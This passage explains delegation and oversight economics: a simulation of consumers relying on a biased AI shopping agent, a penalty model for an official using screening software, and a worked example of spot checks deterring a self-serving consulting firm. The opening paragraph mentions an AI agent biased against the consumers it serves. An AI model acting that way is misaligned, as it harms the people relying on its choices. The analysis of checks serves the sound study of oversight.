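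In Affonso's simulation, choosing an unbiased agent protected consumers far better than overriding a biased one. Consumers who ignored half of a biased agent's choices still lost 15.1%. The loss disappeared without any overrides when the agent judged products only on quality and price.

The official in McLaughlin and Spiess's model can't usually choose her software, but her office can change the penalty. If it also penalized her by 2 for refusing an honest applicant on the software's advice, her loss from either mistake would be 3. Her threshold would then be 3/(3 + 3), or 50%, as it was before she had the software.

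Occasional checks can have a similar effect on an adviser. Aghion and Tirole take the overlap of interests between manager and adviser as given, but note that a company could increase it through recruitment, training or rules. The threat of dismissal could also make an adviser act as though he shared the manager's interests. Suppose a consulting firm gains £1,000 each time a manager accepts a proposal that suits the firm instead of her, but would lose a £50,000 contract if she found out. If she checks one proposal in 20 and a check always reveals the problem, the firm loses an average of £2,500 for each such proposal, which is more than it gains. It therefore does better to propose what she wants, and she can accept the proposals she doesn't check.

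The arrangement fails if she can't recognise a bad proposal when she checks it. If her checks revealed only one problem in five, each bad proposal would cost the firm an average of £500, less than the £1,000 it gains. She would still accept nearly everything, and her records would look almost the same.
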